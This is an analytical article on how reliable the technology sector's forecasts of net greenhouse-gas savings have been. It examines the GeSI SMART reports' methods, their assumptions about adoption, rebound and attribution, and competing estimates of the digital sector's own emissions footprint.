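# How reliable the technology sector's forecasts of net environmental benefit have been

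## What the digital industry promised, and the terms used to judge it

Since the late 1990s, technology companies and sympathetic analysts have argued that digital products save more greenhouse gas emissions than they cause. The best-known version of this argument is *SMART 2020* (2008), which the non-profit Climate Group prepared for the Global e-Sustainability Initiative (GeSI), an association of telecommunications and computing companies. The consultancy McKinsey did the analysis. *SMART 2020* concluded that digital technology could save 7.8 billion tonnes of emissions in 2020, 15% of what the world would otherwise emit that year and five times what the digital sector itself would emit.

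The digital sector here means data centres, communication networks and user devices, and the companies that make and run them. The OECD's *Digital technologies and the environment* (2024) puts the sector's share of global emissions in 2020 at 1.5% to 4%.

The Climate Group's chief executive, Steve Howard, wrote that the team had expected online shopping, telework and remote meetings to make life greener. The analysts attributed only about 0.5 Gt of the promised saving to these changes (a gigatonne, Gt, is a billion tonnes). They found that sensors and software could save far more by reducing waste in electricity grids (2.03 Gt), buildings (1.68 Gt), freight (1.52 Gt), and factory motors and automation (0.97 Gt).

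The five-to-one ratio mattered because McKinsey also expected the sector's own emissions to nearly triple, from 0.53 Gt in 2002 to 1.43 Gt in 2020. Governments had reason to welcome that growth if the sector saved five tonnes elsewhere for every tonne it emitted, but without those savings the growth would simply add to total emissions.

### The terms, for one thermostat

Suppose a household that heats with gas buys a smart thermostat, which turns the heating down when nobody is home. In round numbers chosen for illustration, the household burns 10,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of gas a year and each kWh emits 0.2 kg of CO2e, so its heating emits 2,000 kg a year. CO2e expresses all greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. The thermostat cuts gas use by 10%, which lowers emissions by 200 kg a year.

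Those 200 kg are the **avoided emissions**, the estimated difference between emissions with the product and emissions in an imagined world without it. Industry documents also use the terms "enabling effect", "enablement" or "abatement" for this.

The imagined world is the **baseline**, and nobody can observe it. Suppose the household also insulated its loft that year, and its gas use fell from 10,000 to 7,200 kWh. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the full saving of 2,800 kWh, or 560 kg, to the thermostat. But the insulation alone would have cut gas use to 8,000 kWh, so the thermostat saved only 800 kWh, or 160 kg. With the same meter readings, the first estimate is three and a half times the second. Coroamă, Bergmark and colleagues (2020), in *A Methodology for Assessing the Environmental Effects Induced by ICT Services*, recommend a baseline that projects what would have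 happened without the product, including efficiency gains that were coming anyway. Two of the four work at Ericsson, the network equipment maker, so some people inside the industry share this concern.

The **footprint** is the emissions from making, running and disposing of digital equipment. The **enablement ratio** is the avoided emissions divided by the footprint. If the thermostat and its share of the servers behind it have a footprint of 20 kg a year, the original 200 kg of avoided emissions gives a ratio of ten to one.

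Several things can reduce the 200 kg saving. Heating now costs less, so the household starts to warm the spare room, which adds back 50 kg. This is the **rebound effect**, the part of an expected saving lost when cheaper or easier use leads to more use or to other consumption. The product may also cause **added emissions** elsewhere. The installer's van journey, spread over the thermostat's life, might add 10 kg a year.

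**Attribution** is the rule for deciding who gets credit for a saving. The thermostat saves nothing without a broadband line and a boiler that responds to it, and perhaps the household bought it only because the gas supplier paid half the price. If the thermostat maker, the boiler maker and the network operator each report the full 200 kg, they claim 600 kg in total for a 200 kg saving. A rule that gave the thermostat half the credit would reduce the ten-to-one ratio to five to one without changing how much gas is burned.

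### The formula behind the forecasts

To get from one home to a country, a forecaster needs one more term, the **adoption rate**: the share of possible users who take up the product by a given year. Nearly all the forecasts then follow the same recipe. For each use of the technology, the forecaster multiplies four quantities, and then adds up the uses:

*Avoided emissions = baseline activity × adoption rate × saving per use × emissions per unit, summed over all uses*

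*Net benefit = avoided emissions − rebound − added emissions − footprint*

In a region with a million homes like the one above, the baseline activity is 10 billion kWh of gas. If 30% of homes adopt the thermostat and each saves 10%, avoided emissions come to 60,000 tonnes a year. Subtracting rebound, van journeys and footprint leaves a net benefit of 36,000 tonnes.

Because the terms are multiplied together, modest errors compound. If adoption reaches 15% instead of 30%, and the thermostat saves 5% instead of 10%, avoided emissions fall to 15,000 tonnes, a quarter of the forecast, though neither guess was absurd. In the appendix to GeSI's *#SMARTer2030* (2015), Accenture's modellers listed three main variables (input data such as population and economic growth, the adoption rate, and the effect of the technology), warned that each was uncertain, and asked readers to treat the results with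 caution.

The saving per use is especially easy to get wrong because analysts often take the average from a pilot project and apply it to everybody. Coroamă and colleagues argue that this works only for estimating present savings, and only if the pilot's users were a random sample. Volunteers tend to be keener than later users. The paper cites a review of smart-meter studies in which small volunteer trials reported savings of up to 15 to 20%, while broader studies with random samples found about 2%. Where the only evidence comes from volunteers, Coroamă and colleagues suggest scaling the reported saving down to as little as a tenth or a fifth.

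With a 2% saving, the thermostat would have no net benefit. The household would avoid 40 kg of emissions, but rebound would cancel a quarter of that and the van another 10 kg, leaving 20 kg, the same as the footprint. A brochure could still advertise an enablement ratio of two to one, because the ratio compares avoided emissions with the footprint before the other deductions.

The formula leaves out some effects entirely. The OECD separates the direct effects of digital equipment and its enabling effects in other sectors from systemic effects, which include changes in behaviour. Rebound is a systemic effect, and so are slower shifts in how people live and shop that no list of uses captures well.

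### The main forecasts since 1999

The argument is older than GeSI, and its first prominent version came from outside the industry. Joseph Romm, a former senior official for energy efficiency at the US Department of Energy, made it with two co-authors in *The Internet Economy and Global Warming* (Romm, Rosenfeld and Herrmann, 1999). In 1997 and 1998 the US economy grew by about 4% a year, while energy use rose by only about 1% in total over the two years. Energy intensity, the energy used per dollar of output, fell by more than 3% in each year, after a decade of falling by less than 1% a year. Romm and his co-authors thought the Internet might be part of the reason.

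Romm and his co-authors expected the Internet to save energy in several ways. A warehouse holds more books per square foot than a shop and uses less energy per square foot. Firms that order supplies online hold smaller stocks and make fewer goods that nobody buys. Software can be downloaded instead of shipped on disc, and some people work from home. They thought the Internet could make up to 3 billion square feet of buildings unnecessary, about 5% of US commercial floor space. They estimated that by 2010, replacing paper, construction and other activities could cut industrial energy use and emissions by more than 1.5%. For the economy as a whole, they expected energy intensity to improve by 1.5% a year from 1997 to 2007, and perhaps by 2% or more, while government forecasters assumed 1% or less.

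Even if that number proved exactly right, it would not show that the Internet was responsible for the gains. Romm and colleagues gave other reasons to expect faster gains, including companies' climate programmes and the growth of firms that manage energy for large corporations. They also cited a preliminary government analysis in which growth in sectors that use little energy, such as computer manufacturing and software, accounted for about a third of the recent improvement. Their forecast has no baseline for an American economy with the same companies and policies but no Internet, so it cannot isolate the Internet's share.

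The opposite claim, that digital technology used a great deal of electricity, was also made with bad numbers. The analyst Mark Mills had published an estimate of the Internet's electricity use, and researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, using measured data and better assumptions, arrived at a figure about one-eighth as large.

Romm's team offered no enablement ratio. GeSI's reports made the ratio their headline figure, first in *SMART 2020* and then in *SMARTer 2020* (2012), with analysis by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), and in *#SMARTer2030*. GSMA, the mobile operators' association, followed with *The Enablement Effect* (2019), by the Carbon Trust, a consultancy. In the same year GeSI and Deloitte published *Digital with Purpose*, whose main findings appear in GeSI's *Key Messages*. The newest estimates concern AI. Google published one in 2023, and the International Energy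 Agency and the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues each published one in 2025.

| Year | Work | Analysis | Sponsor | Year the figure is for | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | *The Internet Economy and Global Warming* | Romm and colleagues | Five charitable foundations | 1997–2007 | US energy intensity improves by 1.5% a year, perhaps 2% or more |
| 2008 | *SMART 2020* | The Climate Group, McKinsey | GeSI and member companies | 2020 | 7.8 Gt; 15% of world emissions; 5 times the footprint |
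| 2012 | *SMARTer 2020* | BCG | GeSI and member companies | 2020 | 9.1 Gt; 16.5%; 7 times |
| 2015 | *#SMARTer2030* | Accenture | GeSI and member companies | 2030 | 12 Gt; 20%; nearly 10 times |
| 2019 | *The Enablement Effect* | Carbon Trust | GSMA | 2018 | 2.1 Gt; 10 times the mobile sector's footprint |
| 2019 | *Digital with Purpose* | Deloitte | GeSI | 2030 | Nearly twice the growth in the footprint; 15% of world emissions in an optimistic scenario |
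| 2023 | Google's AI estimate | BCG | Google | 2030 | 5 to 10% of world emissions |
| 2025 | International Energy Agency's AI estimate | Agency staff | The agency | 2035 | 1.4 Gt of carbon dioxide, if existing uses spread widely |
| 2025 | Stern and colleagues' AI estimate | Academics and consultants | Not an industry report | 2035 | 3.2 to 5.4 Gt a year |

The headline figures are less comparable than they look. The ratio of savings to the sector's own emissions rose from five in 2008 to seven in 2012, partly because BCG lowered the forecast of those emissions in 2020 from 1.43 to 1.27 Gt. *Digital with Purpose* compares savings with the growth in the footprint up to 2030, not with the footprint itself. If a sector's emissions grew from 1 Gt to 1.1 Gt, savings of twice the growth would be 0.2 Gt, less than a fifth of what the sector then emits.

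Old figures also stay in use for years. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has cited a 2023 publication for a potential saving of up to 12,080 million tonnes by 2030, the same total Accenture gave in 2015.

### "Could", "will" and "did"

The table mixes three kinds of statement. For the region with a million homes, a *potential* would be that thermostats could save 200,000 tonnes a year if every home had one. A *forecast* would be that they will save 60,000 tonnes in 2030, when 30% of homes will have one. A *count* would be that they saved 20,000 tonnes last year in the 100,000 homes that had one. All three can use the same figure of 200 kg per home, but different evidence would refute each. If the saving does not occur, the forecast is wrong, but whoever stated the potential can always reply that its conditions were never met.

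The GeSI figures are estimates of potential benefits. *SMART 2020* uses "could" throughout its summary and warns of policy, market and behavioural obstacles. In *SMARTer 2020*, BCG assumed that policy and other tools would remove the barriers to adoption. Accenture called its estimates "just one possible scenario".

Restatements of these forecasts sometimes dropped the caution. A chapter heading in *#SMARTer2030* itself states that information and communication technology (ICT) "will deliver" environmental benefits. GeSI's website describes *SMART 2020* as a report that "predicts" the sector's emissions and finds that ICT "will enable" others to make significant reductions, estimated at 7.8 Gt. In 1999, Romm and his co-authors labelled their work "a scenario, and not a prediction", but a year later Romm's organisation, the Center for Energy and Climate Solutions, said it strongly believed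 that Internet technology "will be the keys" to unprecedented savings.

It would therefore be unfair to call *SMART 2020* a failed prediction merely because 7.8 Gt of savings did not appear. Readers can reasonably ask whether its conditions were ever likely to hold, and apply the stricter test wherever a company or government has used the figure as a forecast.

Even a count of savings in a past year relies on an estimate. The GSMA figure, that mobile technology "enabled" savings of 2,135 million tonnes in 2018, is a count of this kind. Analysts can measure how many people used a service, but they have to estimate what those people would have done without it.

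Coroamă and colleagues describe a telecoms company that calculated its services had avoided 10 million tonnes of CO2e in 2010. It attributed most of this to 5.5% of mobile calls replacing a physical meeting. For 2013 it applied the same 5.5% to a much larger number of calls, and its avoided emissions almost tripled, to 29 million tonnes. That would be right only if the need for face-to-face meetings had grown with the number of calls. More probably, people were making extra calls that didn't replace meetings.

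## How the SMART reports arrived at their numbers

To arrive at the 7.8 Gt in *SMART 2020*, McKinsey started with a list of ways to cut the world's emissions and picked out those that depended heavily on digital technology. It did not measure what digital products had saved. The list was a "cost curve", which ranks measures by their cost to society, and McKinsey had already drawn it up with the Swedish power company Vattenfall.

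The Climate Group describes the method in an appendix. McKinsey used projections from the International Energy Agency and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to set a business-as-usual baseline, in which world emissions would rise from 40 Gt in 2002 to 51.9 Gt in 2020. It estimated that available measures could cut the 2020 figure by 21.9 Gt, and judged that digital technology would play a major role in 7.8 Gt of that cut. The other 14.1 Gt would come from measures such as wind power, biofuels and protecting forests.

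McKinsey counted all of a measure's emissions savings towards the 7.8 Gt if the measure needed digital technology, even if it depended on other things too. An efficient factory motor, for example, needs an electronic controller, but it also needs an electrician to fit it and a manager willing to stop the production line.

Seventeen GeSI member companies sponsored the work, including Microsoft, Intel, Cisco, Ericsson, Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone. A representative of The Climate Group chaired the steering committee, and its eight other members worked for technology and telecoms companies. Two of those members, from BT and Cisco, also helped edit the text. The Climate Group calls McKinsey's analysis independent, though it drew partly on data from the companies.

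The sponsors sell sensors, software and network connections, so they had an interest in a high estimate, though that alone does not make it wrong. They also published the assumptions behind most of the estimate, so outsiders can redo the calculations.

### What the 7.8 Gt contains

| Item | Saving in 2020 (Gt) | Some of McKinsey's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Smart grids | 2.03 | Grid losses fall by 30% in developed countries and 38% in developing ones |
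| Smart buildings | 1.68 | Better design cuts emissions by 30 to 40% in 60% of new buildings |
| Smart logistics | 1.52 | Better planning of delivery networks cuts road transport by 14%, and better truck itineraries cut it by another 14% |
| Motors and factory automation | 0.97 | Smart controls make motor systems 30% more efficient and reach 60% of them |
| Replacing physical goods and travel | 0.46, rounded to 0.5 | CDs and DVDs disappear; video calls replace 30% of business travel |
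| Everything else | About 1.1 | None in the appendix |

Most of these savings are a saving per use multiplied by an adoption rate. For motors, a 30% saving in 60% of systems cuts emissions by 18%. McKinsey says it estimated the impact of individual measures in motors, logistics, buildings and grids from expert interviews. The percentages are therefore mostly informed judgements, and few are based on measurements from large groups of users.

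The last row of the table is easy to overlook because The Climate Group gives it no chapter. About 0.4 Gt of the savings in that row comes from more efficient power stations, including plants that supply both heat and electricity. The rest comes from private transport: better journey planning, traffic monitoring and efficient vehicles such as plug-in cars. Digital controls help with all of these, but few people would call a plug-in car mainly a digital product. Without this row, the total falls to 6.7 Gt.

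McKinsey then compared the 7.8 Gt with its forecast of the sector's own emissions in 2020, 1.43 Gt. The forecast includes printers but not televisions or games consoles. The ratio is 5.5, which The Climate Group reported as "five times". Without the unexplained 1.1 Gt, it would have been 4.7.

### The obstacles and the adoption rates

The Climate Group acknowledged several obstacles. In China, factory managers feared that installing smart motor controls would interrupt production and lose them revenue. Machine makers had little reason to fit the controls, because buyers rarely chose machines for their energy use. European road freight was split among many small operators who could not easily share loads. In North America, the architects and developers who would pay for smart buildings would not get the savings on energy bills. Most of India's state-owned electricity distributors were in poor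 financial health, and the country had no national plan for smart grids.

Yet several of the adoption rates look hard to reconcile with the obstacles, most clearly for telework. Only 1 to 2% of the US workforce teleworked in 2005, and 54% of companies in a survey thought that it made collaboration difficult, but McKinsey assumed that telework would affect 30 to 40% of the working population in developed countries in 2020. The main text of *SMART 2020* cites earlier "conservative" estimates that video calls could replace 5 to 20% of business travel, while the appendix uses 30%.

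Other assumed adoption rates were more plausible. Chinese factories replaced about 10% of their motors each year, so smart controls could physically have reached 60% of systems by 2020 if most buyers had chosen them. Buildings take up new technology more slowly. The Climate Group put the cycle at 15 years for commercial buildings and 20 to 25 years for homes, both longer than the 12 years left before the target date.

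### One item in full: smart grids

A smart grid is an electricity network with sensors, meters and software that let its operator see where power is going and control it more closely. Smart grids were the largest item in *SMART 2020*, and McKinsey built the estimate for them from four measures.

The biggest is a cut in the electricity lost between power stations and customers. McKinsey assumed that losses would fall from 14% to 10% of electricity in developed countries and from 24% to 15% in developing ones. It also gave worldwide averages, with which the calculation runs as follows (a terawatt-hour, TWh, is a billion kilowatt-hours):

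- The world generates 25,000 TWh in 2020 and loses about 18% of it, which McKinsey enters as 4,400 TWh.
- Smart grids prevent 35% of these losses, which saves 1,540 TWh.
- Each kilowatt-hour causes 0.55 kg of CO2e, so the saving is about 0.85 Gt.

The published figure is slightly higher, 0.90 Gt.

Smart grids make it easier to connect wind and solar power. McKinsey assumed that this would cut emissions per kilowatt-hour by 10% in developed countries and 5% in developing ones, saving 0.83 Gt, just under 6% of the 14.26 Gt it expected the power sector to emit. Software can help a grid cope with variable supply, but the saving also requires building wind farms.

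McKinsey also assumed that households and businesses would cut their consumption by 5% if meters showed them how much they used. It applied this cut to 75% of new homes, 60% of new commercial buildings and half of existing buildings. The published saving is 0.28 Gt. A rough check supports this figure, since McKinsey expected 11.7 Gt from buildings, including the electricity they use, and 5% of half of that is 0.29 Gt.

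The smallest measure is demand management, which shifts electricity use away from peak times so that fewer power stations have to be kept in reserve. McKinsey assumed that this would cut the reserve by 3% and save 0.02 Gt.

*0.90 + 0.83 + 0.28 + 0.02 = 2.03 Gt*

Adding the four figures slightly overstates the total, because each kilowatt-hour saved avoids fewer emissions when electricity is cleaner. If electricity were 6% cleaner, the 0.90 Gt from lower losses would shrink by about 0.05 Gt.

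The table below shows what happens to the total when each main assumption is halved and everything else stays the same.

| Assumption halved | Smart grids (Gt) | All savings (Gt) | Ratio to the footprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.03 | 7.80 | 5.5 |
| Cut in grid losses | 1.58 | 7.35 | 5.1 |
| Cut in carbon intensity | 1.62 | 7.39 | 5.2 |
| Cut in customers' consumption | 1.89 | 7.66 | 5.4 |
| All three | 1.03 | 6.80 | 4.8 |

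No single assumption changes the ratio much, because the total has dozens of parts. Errors that all run in the same direction are more serious. If people everywhere adopted the technologies half as widely as McKinsey assumed, the 7.8 Gt would fall to 3.9 Gt and the ratio to 2.7. That could easily happen, since a weak carbon price or too little investment would slow many of the measures at once.

The grid estimate depended most on an inconspicuous assumption about how much electricity grids lose. When BCG redid the estimate for *SMARTer 2020* four years later, it kept nearly the same cut in losses, 30%, but assumed that grids lose 7% of the world's electricity, where McKinsey had assumed 18%. The estimated saving dropped from 0.90 to 0.33 Gt. Putting 7% into McKinsey's own formula gives 0.34 Gt, so the lower baseline explains almost the whole difference.

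Theft is another reason to doubt the loss figure. India lost 32% of its electricity in 2007, and The Climate Group notes that this includes theft. One Delhi utility cut its losses from 53% to 23% with better monitoring and control, which suggests that large reductions are possible. But stolen electricity is still used. If a household that used to steal power starts paying for it, recorded losses fall by the full amount it was stealing, while generation falls only if the household uses less. Some of the reduction in recorded losses from smart grids would therefore save no emissions.

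### 2012: new items make up for lower estimates

BCG produced *SMARTer 2020* for GeSI with money from twelve companies. Deutsche Telekom, Ericsson, Microsoft and Nokia were the major sponsors. Skip Laitner of the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy and Mike Berners-Lee of Small World Consulting reviewed it as outside analysts. BCG named 24 experts it had consulted or interviewed, 19 of whom worked for BCG or the sponsoring companies.

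The new total for 2020 was 9.1 Gt, or 16.5% of a baseline that had grown to 55 Gt. BCG called the increase from 7.8 Gt "an encouraging trend" and credited new technology, better data and the higher baseline. An appendix to *SMARTer 2020* breaks the change down:

*7.8 − 0.1 (obsolete items) + 3.1 (new items) − 1.7 (revised estimates) = 9.1 Gt*

The estimates for the original list had therefore fallen by almost a quarter, to 6.0 Gt. BCG attributed the revisions to newer data and a slightly more conservative approach. Dividing 6.0 Gt by BCG's forecast of the sector's own footprint, 1.27 Gt, gives a ratio of 4.7, lower than in 2008. Some items are hard to classify as old or new. For example, BCG counts time-of-day electricity pricing as new, though it replaces McKinsey's item on customer information. Moving it to the original list raises the ratio only to 4.9.

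Half of the 3.1 Gt of new savings came from farming, which McKinsey had left out. The largest new item was livestock management, at 0.70 Gt. BCG started from 9.93 Gt of livestock-related emissions and a finding that cattle on well-managed pasture emit 20% less methane. It assumed that half of livestock farming in developed countries and a fifth in developing ones would adopt such methods, and that each group of countries produces half of the emissions. Together these assumptions give an average saving of 7%, or 0.70 Gt. BCG credited the full 20% reduction to digital technology, although it comes from good pasture management, which farmers can achieve without wireless sensors.

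BCG acknowledged the problem in its notes on the limits of the estimates, writing that digital technology plays a direct part in some measures, such as telework, and an indirect part in others, such as connecting renewable energy. It said it counted the whole of each saving because it was "impossible to allocate a fraction" to the technology. But the appendix to *SMARTer 2020* shows that BCG sometimes allocated a fraction. For precision farming, it assumed that digital technology would cause 20% of the expected gain in productivity. For renewable power, it counted 25% of the worldwide saving but 100% in its separate estimate for China.

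BCG also warned that the forecasts depended on things nobody could know, such as energy prices and government policy, and that it had not tested how the total would respond to different assumptions. The appendix suggests that such a test was badly needed, because two of its estimates use different figures for emissions from the world's electricity generation. The estimate for grid losses implies about 16 Gt, while the estimate for time-of-day prices starts from 21.48 Gt.

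Nine items in BCG's total, worth about 2.1 Gt, repeat McKinsey's figures from 2008, including telework at 0.26 Gt and energy-saving driving at 0.25 Gt. Where BCG did update an item, it often kept McKinsey's percentages and changed only the emissions they applied to. For example, both reports put the saving from factory automation at 15% in a third of cases, or 5% overall. McKinsey applied the 5% to roughly 6 Gt, mainly from electricity, and got 0.29 Gt. BCG applied it to 14.3 Gt from a much wider range of industrial energy use and got 0.72 Gt. The estimate more than doubled without any new evidence on how much automation saves.

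### 2015: nine countries stand for the world

Accenture moved the target year to 2030 in *#SMARTer2030*. Nine companies sponsored the report, most prominently BT, Deutsche Telekom, Fujitsu, Microsoft and Verizon. Laitner and Berners-Lee again reviewed the main conclusions.

Accenture also changed the method. It defined twelve "use cases", such as smart buildings, smart manufacturing, online learning and connected cars, and modelled each one in nine countries: Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Germany, India, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the United States. For each use case, it applied the same expected percentage saving in every country. It used one adoption curve for the mostly rich members of the OECD and another for all other countries.

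To extrapolate from nine countries to the world, Accenture sorted all countries into four groups by income, emissions per person, energy use and number of Internet users. It then scaled up the results within each group according to the modelled countries' share of it. If they made up 40% of a group, for example, Accenture would multiply their savings by 2.5. Three of the groups had only two modelled countries each. The nine include the biggest emitters, however, which makes the extrapolation less drastic than it sounds. By the emissions figures in *SMARTer 2020*, six of them produced 22 Gt in 2008, nearly half of the world total.

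The projected saving was 12.1 Gt: 3.6 Gt from transport (including avoided journeys), 2.7 Gt from manufacturing, 2.0 Gt each from farming and buildings, and 1.8 Gt from energy. GeSI presented this as a 20% cut in global emissions, but it is 19% of the 63.5 Gt baseline, the IPCC's business-as-usual projection for 2030.

That baseline already assumed that countries would connect more wind and solar power to their grids, so it already included the 1.8 Gt that Accenture counted as savings from energy. GeSI disclosed this overlap and subtracted it when claiming that digital technology could hold emissions at their 2015 level. The baseline rises by 11.1 Gt between 2015 and 2030, and the remaining 10.3 Gt of savings nearly offsets that rise. But GeSI left the overlap in the two most quoted figures, the 20% and the ratio of nearly ten. Without it, savings are 16% of the baseline, about the same share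 as in the 2012 report, and the ratio is 8.2.

Accenture did try to avoid counting the same car journey twice. It first worked out how much remote work, learning, shopping, banking and healthcare would reduce travel, then applied the savings from smoother traffic and connected cars only to the remaining distance. But it assumed a large reduction, with online services alone cutting the total distance travelled by 27%.

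### What each report did about rebound

The Climate Group discussed rebound openly in 2008, giving the example of more efficient transport, which lowers the price of goods and so increases demand for them. It wrote that without a cap on emissions or something similar, "there is no guarantee" that greater efficiency would not increase emissions. McKinsey quantified such responses only for telework. It assumed that commuting by car would fall by 80% among those affected, but that their other car travel would rise by 20% and emissions from homes by 15%. The assumptions for the other items show no deduction for rebound, so the 7.8 Gt is close to what would be saved if lower costs did not change anyone's behaviour.

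*SMARTer 2020* states that its results exclude rebound. BCG considered the effects important but too complicated to model, and saw no agreed method for doing so. That was a fair description of the difficulty, but leaving rebound out has the same effect on the total as assuming it is zero, and BCG's own examples suggest it is above zero. BCG noted that efficient light bulbs had increased demand for lighting, and that quicker journeys encourage more people to drive.

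Rebound is not among the three main variables that Accenture listed in its account of the method for *#SMARTer2030*.

### Why the ratio rose, and why GeSI claimed less in 2019

GeSI's summary of the 2015 report lists the ratios from its three reports side by side, and they seem to show the technology becoming more useful with each report.

| Report | Baseline (Gt) | Savings (Gt) | Sector's footprint (Gt) | Ratio | Ratio with the 2008 footprint |
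|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SMART 2020* | 51.9 in 2020 | 7.8 | 1.43 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| *SMARTer 2020* | 55 in 2020 | 9.1 | 1.27 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| *#SMARTer2030* | 63.5 in 2030 | 12.1 | 1.25 | 9.7 | 8.4 |

The last column shows what the ratio would have been if the forecast for the sector's own emissions had stayed at 1.43 Gt. A little over a quarter of the rise from 5.5 to 9.7 comes from the drop in that forecast. The forecast fell partly because devices became more efficient and partly because Accenture left out ordinary printers, which McKinsey had counted.

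Larger forecast savings account for the rest of the rise, and much of that growth has little to do with better technology. In 2012 the total grew because BCG added farming and other new items. In 2015 it grew partly because the baseline was larger. Applying BCG's 16.5% to 63.5 Gt would give 10.5 Gt, and the 1.8 Gt of renewable energy included in the baseline more than accounts for the remaining 1.6 Gt of the 12.1 Gt total. None of the three reports checked its predecessor's forecast against savings that had occurred, so the rising ratio is not evidence that the benefits were growing.

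GeSI's 2019 report, *Digital with Purpose*, put the savings at nearly seven times the growth in the sector's footprint over the same period, whereas the earlier reports had divided the savings by the whole footprint. Dividing by growth alone gives a higher ratio for the same savings, so the savings in tonnes probably fell much more than the drop from nearly ten to nearly seven suggests. GeSI's earlier reports put the footprint at 0.91 Gt in 2011 and 1.25 Gt in 2030. Seven times that growth would be about 2.4 Gt, compared with the 12.1 Gt that Accenture had found. The periods differ, so this comparison is only rough.

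The newer comparison is also more useful for deciding what to build next, because a government considering whether to welcome more data centres and devices needs to compare the extra emissions they cause with the extra savings they bring. A ratio of totals does not show this, since it mixes new equipment with old and could stay high even if the latest additions saved nothing. *Digital with Purpose* still estimated that digital technology could save 15% of world emissions, the same share that had been the main finding of *SMART 2020*, but only in an optimistic scenario.

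## Forecasts of the sector's own emissions

In *SMART 2020*, McKinsey forecast that the digital sector would emit 1.43 Gt in 2020, or 2.8% of the world emissions it expected that year. This forecast is easier to check than the forecast savings because electricity bills and company accounts record much of what the sector uses, and nobody has to estimate what emissions would have been without the sector.

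McKinsey's forecast was far too high. *ICT Sector Electricity Consumption and Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Malmodin, Lövehagen and colleagues, 2023), the later estimate closest to it in scope, put the sector's 2020 emissions at 764 million tonnes (Mt), or 1.4% of the world total. That is a little over half of McKinsey's figure. BCG's revised forecast of 2012, 1.27 Gt, was also too high, by two-thirds. Jens Malmodin works at Ericsson, whose summary, *ICT used about 4% of the global electricity in the use stage* (2025), gives the 2023 paper's main result.

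McKinsey had expected the sector's emissions to grow rapidly. According to Ericsson, data traffic grew about 40-fold between 2007 and 2020, but the sector's electricity use and emissions stayed almost the same, excluding new connected devices such as smart meters and cameras. Equipment became more efficient, and electricity became cleaner.

Overestimating the footprint makes the enablement ratio too low. If the full 7.8 Gt of savings had appeared in 2020, the ratio would have been ten to one rather than 5.5 to one. McKinsey's 2008 forecast may have been wrong in other ways, but it did not make the sector look better by understating its emissions.

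The 764 Mt estimate also has weaknesses. Malmodin's team had data from about 150 companies, which covered 80% of network subscriptions and 55% of data-centre electricity but only 35% of supply-chain emissions. In *The real climate and transformative impact of ICT*, Freitag, Berners-Lee and colleagues (2021) noted that companies had supplied some of the data for Malmodin's earlier work in confidence, so outsiders could not check it, and that both of that work's authors were employed by telecoms firms. (Mike Berners-Lee reviewed GeSI's 2012 and 2015 reports.) Freitag and colleagues did not suggest that the numbers were wrong, and they noted that Malmodin used newer data than his rivals and counted more kinds of equipment.

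### Where each estimate draws its boundary

Freitag and colleagues compared the work of three research groups, led by Malmodin, by Anders Andrae of the equipment maker Huawei, and by Lotfi Belkhir. Much of the groups' disagreement came from what they counted, above all whether they included televisions. Freitag and colleagues adjusted the studies to the same scope, including televisions and other consumer electronics, and estimated emissions of 1.0 to 1.7 Gt in 2020, or 1.8 to 2.8% of the world total. Malmodin's figures fit this range. Ericsson puts entertainment and media, mostly television, at about 350 Mt, and adding that to the 764 Mt gives 1.1 Gt.

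All three groups used life cycle analysis, which adds up the emissions from each step in making, using and discarding a product. For a smartphone, an analyst would count the chips, the screen, the assembly and the shipping. But the chip factory also buys insurance, and the insurer heats its offices. This chain has no end, so the analyst has to stop somewhere, and the total leaves out any emissions beyond that point. Freitag and colleagues call this "truncation error". They estimated the missing emissions from input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. Including them raised the footprint to between 1.2 and 2.2 Gt, or 2.1 to 3.9% of world emissions, though they stressed that the figures were rough.

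In *Between 2010 and 2021, global emissions from digital technologies were largely obscured* (2026), Axenbeck, Kunkel and colleagues treated hardware, communications and IT services as the digital industries. They used input-output tables to trace the emissions behind everything those industries supplied. The total for 2021 was 2.14 Gt, or 4.1% of world emissions.

Unlike Malmodin, Axenbeck and colleagues include the digital parts and services that other industries buy, such as the electronics in a car. These account for 42% of the total, or 0.9 Gt. Axenbeck and colleagues leave out emissions from the electricity that people's phones, computers and other devices use, which Malmodin includes. These emissions were a little over 0.2 Gt in 2020, according to Ericsson's figures.

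Whether to count the chips in a car towards the technology sector's own emissions depends on the purpose. There is a good case for counting them in an enablement ratio, because Accenture credited digital technology with the savings from connected cars and smart factories, which would be impossible without the electronics inside the cars and machines.

The last column of the table divides McKinsey's 7.8 Gt by each footprint, as if the savings had appeared in full.

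| Estimate | Emissions (Gt) | Share of world emissions | Boundary | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SMART 2020* forecast for 2020 | 1.43 | 2.8% of the baseline | Devices, networks and data centres, without televisions | 5.5 |
| Malmodin and colleagues, 2020 | 0.76 | 1.4% | The same, plus connected devices such as smart meters | 10.2 |
| Freitag and colleagues, 2020, from published studies | 1.0–1.7 | 1.8–2.8% | Adds televisions and other consumer electronics | 4.6–7.8 |
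| Freitag and colleagues, 2020, adjusted | 1.2–2.2 | 2.1–3.9% | Adds missing supply-chain emissions | 3.5–6.5 |
| Axenbeck and colleagues, 2021 | 2.14 | 4.1% | Full supply chains and digital inputs to other industries, without the electricity devices use | 3.6 |

The choice of boundary alone can therefore move the ratio from below four to above ten. It also explains much of the OECD's range of 1.5% to 4% for the sector's share of world emissions.

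The studies agree more closely on how fast the sector's emissions grew than on how large they were. Axenbeck and colleagues found that emissions rose by 9% between 2010 and 2021, slightly more slowly than world emissions. Ericsson found that they rose by 5% between 2015 and 2020. Both increases are far smaller than McKinsey expected.

### Forecasts that erred towards alarm

Critics of the industry also overestimated its footprint, sometimes by much more. In 1999, Mark Mills and Peter Huber wrote in *Forbes* that the Internet already used about 8% of US electricity, and that half the grid could be powering the digital economy within a decade. Mills's estimate of the Internet's electricity use that year was about eight times too high. He and Huber had assumed that a typical PC and its accessories drew about 1,000 watts, several times what Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley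 National Laboratory considered realistic. Two decades later, the whole digital sector used about 4% of the world's electricity. The American share may well be higher, but not by enough to make the forecast correct.

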